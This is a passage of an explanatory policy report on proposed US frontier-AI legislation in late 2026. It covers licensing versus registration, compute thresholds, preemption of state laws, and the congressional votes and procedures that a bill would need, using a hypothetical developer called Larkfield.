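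One of Senator Mark Warner's several testing proposals, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models at least 21 days ahead, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Incident reporting under the bill would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). This is probably the bill he planned to bring up in the Senate on September 24. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) describes that bill as requiring safety testing before companies release new models. If they are the same bill, the Act would require testing before release, and Larkfield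 could train its model without permission.

### Do any of the bills license training?

No developer would need government permission to start a training run under the Risk Evaluation Act, the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's wording comes closest to requiring it, since a large developer "may not develop" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. But the Commerce Department could not refuse a complete statement, so this is registration, like the statements that New York and Illinois require. The only licences in the bill are for auditors.

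The Sanders–Casar pause would forbid advanced development for everyone, which is more restrictive than licensing while it lasts. The new agency might later license some runs. Two other proposals would control the release of models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework, not yet a bill, under which auditors would check that a model met federal standards before its developer released it (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

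Nuclear power is an example of a full licensing system. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it is illegal to build or run a commercial reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company sends the NRC its design, an analysis of possible accidents, and evidence that it has the skill and money to do the work. NRC engineers check the calculations, an independent committee of experts gives its view, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing. The NRC may issue a licence only if it finds that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. NRC inspectors then work at the site, and the agency can later suspend or revoke the licence.

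Traditionally a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Under a similar system for AI, Larkfield would need permission to start its run in December and again to release the model in September. More recent reactor projects have used a combined licence, but the NRC still checks that the builder has met the conditions before the operator loads fuel. The combined licences for Georgia's Vogtle project took almost four years, from the application in March 2008 to approval in February 2012. If an AI developer waited that long, its planned model would be out of date before training began.

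A more serious difference than the delay is that engineers can calculate from a reactor's drawings how hot the core will get if a pump fails, but nobody can work out from a training plan whether the finished model will be able to design a pathogen. The government also had its own reactors and thousands of nuclear scientists before it licensed private reactors, whereas most of the people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies a licensing agency would regulate.

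### The case for and against licensing

People who want licences mostly worry about harm that nobody can undo. For example, fining a developer doesn't recover model weights that have already been put online. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license models above some level of capability and revoke licences if needed. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested the same year that governments consider licensing, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and a model can spread beyond anyone's control once its weights are online.

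Warner has made a similar argument for rules that apply before release. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he said of another Senate bill that he thought relied too much on reporting, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act helps, but officials can use it only if they learn about the danger in time and show that it is imminent. Under a licence, the developer has to make its case first, and it can't release the model while the evidence is unclear.

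Critics respond that licensing would protect the leading companies, and some noted that Altman was running one of them when he proposed it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licences would concentrate the industry and become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Waiting for a licence may entrench large companies more than the paperwork does. Renting 100,000 chips at an illustrative $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day, so a six-month wait would cost Larkfield about $870 million if its cluster sat idle. An established company could use the same chips to serve its customers while it waited.

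The usual reply is that a company able to afford a run above 10^26 operations is not a small business. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes Representative Scott Franklin making a similar point about the FRONTIER Act, which he says leaves start-ups alone by tying its duties to heavy spending on AI. That works for now, but if training keeps getting cheaper, universities and modest-sized companies will eventually cross a fixed threshold too. Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

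Licensing would be hardest on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain these models to remove their refusals, so officials would have to judge them as though they had no safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that restricting who may develop and share models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that the law should regulate harmful uses instead. He is right that open models let outsiders study and build on work they could never pay for. But regulating uses depends on catching the user, which would do little good after someone had released a pathogen. A licence for open models would be easier to justify if officials could refuse it only for a short list of dangers like that one.

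The strongest objection may be that the government doesn't know enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a co-developer of the idea of licensed private auditors writes that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Licensing auditors is meant to address this, because private specialists can move faster than a federal agency. Companies have objected even to the audits and data sharing in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

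Licensing auditors under the FRONTIER Act wouldn't entirely solve the problem of officials being unable to judge models. Before granting a licence, Commerce would have to find that every element of the auditor's plan is adequate to ensure that catastrophic risks from the models it assesses are acceptably managed, and officials who can't judge a model will struggle to judge such a plan. Developers would also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, although Commerce could revoke the licence of one that missed a serious failure.

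A licence to train could depend on easier questions, such as whether a data centre is well guarded, whether agents in testing can reach the internet, and whether somebody is watching the run and can stop it. Officials can check these things without predicting what the model will be able to do. Such checks would have been relevant to this summer's break-ins. They would not show whether the finished model was safe to release, so a separate test would still be necessary.

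### What should trigger the law?

A developer knows roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, which makes compute the obvious trigger for any duty that applies during training. The trouble is how quickly a fixed number goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, the compute needed after *t* months is:

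C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

For Larkfield's run of 3 × 10^26 operations, setting C(t) to 10^26 gives *t* = 8 × log₂(3), or about 13 months. If that trend continued, by early 2028 a rival could train an equally capable model without crossing the 10^26 threshold in any of these bills that use it. Across the full range of estimates, this would become possible between eight and 22 months after Larkfield's model.

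So a fixed threshold might need to come down over time, but the FRONTIER Act would only let Commerce raise it. The same section directs Commerce to take better algorithms into account, which is hard to do properly if it can't lower the threshold. There is a reasonable argument for raising the threshold, since society may get better at defending itself against older models' abilities as models improve, and a threshold that never rose would eventually cover ordinary products. But that depends on the danger, because patches can protect computers from an old hacking tool, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous for much longer.

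The AI Kill Switch Act uses the price of the computation instead. At $2 an hour, an H100 chip running at 40% utilisation performs about 7.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar, so $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25. If the price halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26. The threshold in operations would therefore rise as computation got cheaper, while the number of operations needed for a dangerous model fell, unless Homeland Security changed the dollar figure in its yearly update. The Act lets the department raise or lower that figure.

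The FRONTIER Act would count a company as a large developer only if it had both high revenue and high spending. Revenue indicates fairly well who can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors, spent $4 billion of it on training and had no sales would not qualify, so it could train the most capable model in the country without a framework, an audit or registration. Congress could fix this by letting either high revenue or high spending trigger the duties.

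A capability trigger measures dangerous abilities directly, as the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 does, so it would cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking. But someone has to train and test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, which is too late to require a licence for the training. The developer also has a reason to make its tests easy. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve as a first filter, with closer examination deciding what a developer must do next. But Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, warned that year that compute is too loosely connected to risk for thresholds to work well.

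The European Union combines the two. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights. Larkfield's cluster would pass that threshold in less than three days. If Larkfield planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run would cross the threshold, but it would not need permission to train.

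The figure only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is not that dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. A federal statute that let officials designate models below its threshold could cover the rival whose efficient model stayed under 10^26. But officials would first have to learn about the model, and a company below the threshold would have no duty to report it.

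## How a bill could pass, and why none has

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but the committees have to start again. Larkfield's training run begins on December 15 and will finish about ten weeks into the new Congress, almost certainly before any statute could affect it.

### The House package of 2026

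Representatives Obernolte and Trahan first put their proposals into the 269-page discussion draft of June 4, which covered frontier safety, research funding, cybersecurity, school curriculums and worker training. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena, any of which could have held it up. Obernolte and Trahan divided it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject, and the House Science Committee approved its share in July. By mid-September, none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

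The House referred the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and also to the Science Committee for the parts within its remit. Even the smaller bill therefore had two committees to satisfy. A committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and then a "markup", the meeting where members amend and vote on it. After that, the majority's leaders decide whether the whole House votes on it.

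On September 1, Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill, calling existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN. Three days later, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but the House recessed until after the election. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be recombined into one bill for a floor vote in December.

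The Energy and Commerce Committee does not appear to have held that hearing by early December. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version of the bill, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

House members can bypass a committee with a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote if a majority of the House signs it. Democrats held 214 seats on Election Day, so they could have reached the usual 218 signatures with four Republicans. But a bill must first sit in committee for 30 days on which the House meets, and those days accumulate slowly because the House is away in August and October.

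Congress can move faster when the people in charge agree on a text. Four Senate committee leaders, two from each party, unveiled a deal on construction permits on September 30, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026) announced final passage by the House on December 1, 62 days after the deal was unveiled and during an election season. The Senate had put the deal into a bill that the House had already passed, so the House only had to accept the new text. The FRONTIER Act has been public for more than 62 days, but the two lawmakers who wrote it no longer agree on what it should contain.

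### How many Republicans each step needs

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats in November. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reported on December 2 that three seats were still undecided. Minnesota is due to certify a recount in a district where the Democrat led by 324 votes on December 8, and Louisiana holds two runoffs on December 12. In the Senate, Democrats will go from 47 seats to 56, leaving Republicans with 44, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

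The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats from January | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

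House Democrats could lose 41 of their members and still pass a bill. Democrats have less room for defections in the Senate, because they need a Republican vote to replace each Democrat who votes no. If three Democrats who want a ban on superintelligence rejected an audit bill as too weak, ending debate would take seven Republican votes instead of four.

Three Republican senators have worked on AI safety bills. Josh Hawley co-wrote the Risk Evaluation Act, while John Thune and Ted Cruz are revising a 2023 bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. WLRN reported that, according to Politico's sources, drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating harm from their models. The three senators are one short of the four, and they are backing different bills.

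Democrats can't easily avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule, because a testing mandate would not qualify for the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. A Senate majority could change the rule, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding the veto would require a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it to Congress. If he does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it. If a bill passed this month reached Trump after about December 22, he could therefore kill it by leaving it unsigned until this Congress ended. It would then be too late for Congress to override him.

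### Would Trump sign one?

On September 14 Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports. He also dismissed as a "hoax" the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on November 20 he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times.

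The White House has also opposed a modest state bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. In February the White House told the state senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a committee with no votes against it but died in the Senate.

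However, the White House has asked Congress for a national standard, and the September accord mentions turning its commitments into law. Trump might sign a disclosure law that overrode state laws, but he seems much less likely to sign a testing mandate that left them in place.

### What developers and safety groups want

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, Reuters reported, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still asking for tighter ones in late November. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September for slowing the development of AI capabilities, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. None of these statements commits a company to a particular bill, and xAI is still challenging California's and Minnesota's AI laws in court.

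The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a single set of national AI rules. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it gives little indication of what the three frontier laws cost.

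Many safety groups like the FRONTIER Act but want it changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes this position in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but adds that passing it "still seems like a pretty heavy lift". In the same document, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asks that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Trahan's office chose these quotations to promote the bill, so the reservations are more informative than the praise.

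Voters care about AI and data centres, but it's hard to tell which concerns matter to them. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll grouped AI with data centres, it doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those worried about engineered pathogens.

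### The bargain over state laws

Most attempts at a federal law have offered developers relief from differing state rules in exchange for accepting federal duties. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Trahan presented the July bill as giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Republicans could support it for the same reason.

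In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the other half of the trade, the discussion draft's three-year freeze on state laws. They warned that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, signed the letter. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he said at a debate on December 1, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

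Letting stricter state laws stand, as Trahan's November outline would, should help win support from Democrats and state officials, but it gives developers much less. They would take on the federal duties and still have to comply with stricter state laws, including any passed later.

Courts may also find it hard to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 48 hours, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but fined companies $1 million a day. If the statute told courts to compare whole laws, they would have to weigh the state's shorter deadline against the higher federal penalty. If it told them to compare each provision separately, Larkfield might have to follow the state's deadline and face both penalties.

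The two sides are closer on frontier safety than on AI law in general. Fiefia wants states to keep regulating deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group EPIC, told the same audience that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective".

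These positions leave room for a narrower deal. Congress could copy the strictest duties in the three state laws, such as Illinois's audit and the 72-hour deadline, and override state rules on catastrophic risk only once the federal ones were in force. All other AI laws would stay in place. Large developers will soon have to meet those duties anyway, so the deal would add little to their obligations. States could no longer set stricter rules on catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to keep the federal standard up to date.

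### Adding AI rules to the defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill 65 years in a row, so the annual bill attracts measures that can't pass alone, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). In December 2020, Congress used the bill to create a federal reporting duty through the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of private companies to report their owners to the Treasury. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to the Act, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

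This year's bill is behind schedule. The House passed its version in July, but the Senate failed to get the 60 votes needed to begin debate on its own version. Negotiators are therefore expected to merge the House bill with the Senate committee's version informally. Senator Tim Kaine expects the defense policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

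No final text appears to have been published by early December, so whether it will include AI safety rules is still open. The best-known push is to add restrictions on exports of AI chips to China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to replace him as speaker, both support this, according to Lau and colleagues. These restrictions would limit what Nvidia can sell abroad but would not require Larkfield to report, test or get a licence for anything.

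A short section requiring the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs would fit into the defense bill more easily than the whole FRONTIER Act. But the leaders who negotiate the final text usually consult the committees responsible for an added subject, so the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee could still object. An attempt to add preemption to the defense bill failed last year.

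### What Congress can do without passing a law

Democrats will control the committees in both chambers from January. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports that they plan to use their subpoena powers for a wide range of investigations. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the likely subjects.

| Tool | Does it need the president's signature? | What it could require of Larkfield |
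|---|---|---|
| Hearing | No | Nothing, if its executives decline the invitation |
| Subpoena | No | Existing records and sworn testimony |
| Resolution that does not go to the president | No | Nothing, though it can state what Congress wants |
| Condition in a spending bill | Yes, unless Congress overrides a veto | Nothing directly, unless it sells to the government or takes federal money |
| New duty in the defense bill | Yes, unless Congress overrides a veto | Whatever the text says |

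In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress's power to make laws includes the power to compel the information it needs to make them. That power clearly covers an inquiry into whether to set a compute threshold, so a committee could subpoena Larkfield's training logs, its test results and its emails about when to release the model. But like an FTC order under section 6(b), a subpoena couldn't make Larkfield run a new test or delay the release, and the committee would first have to know whom to ask.

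A company that defies a congressional subpoena can be hard to punish. Contempt of Congress carries between one month and a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to Trump. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to order a private company to comply, and the House can authorise its own lawsuit. Either route could take months, though a developer that wants customers to trust it may prefer to avoid the dispute.

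Congress can't create a general duty by resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Spending conditions must go through the same process because they are part of a bill. The current funding law expires on December 11, so Congress has an early opportunity to add conditions.

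A condition in a spending bill could give CAISI money to test more models, or bar agencies from buying any model whose developer had refused to let CAISI test it. Larkfield, which has no government contracts, could ignore both. Annual spending conditions also normally expire with the money, so Congress would have to renew them each year. Lawmakers often put other instructions to agencies in the reports that accompany spending bills. These instructions don't need the president's signature, and agencies usually follow them to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them, but they are not legally binding.

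Some Democrats want a single new committee on AI. Jeffries did not rule out a select panel in October, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, on December 1. Without a new committee, a broad AI bill in 2027 would face the same competing claims that led Obernolte and Trahan to split theirs.
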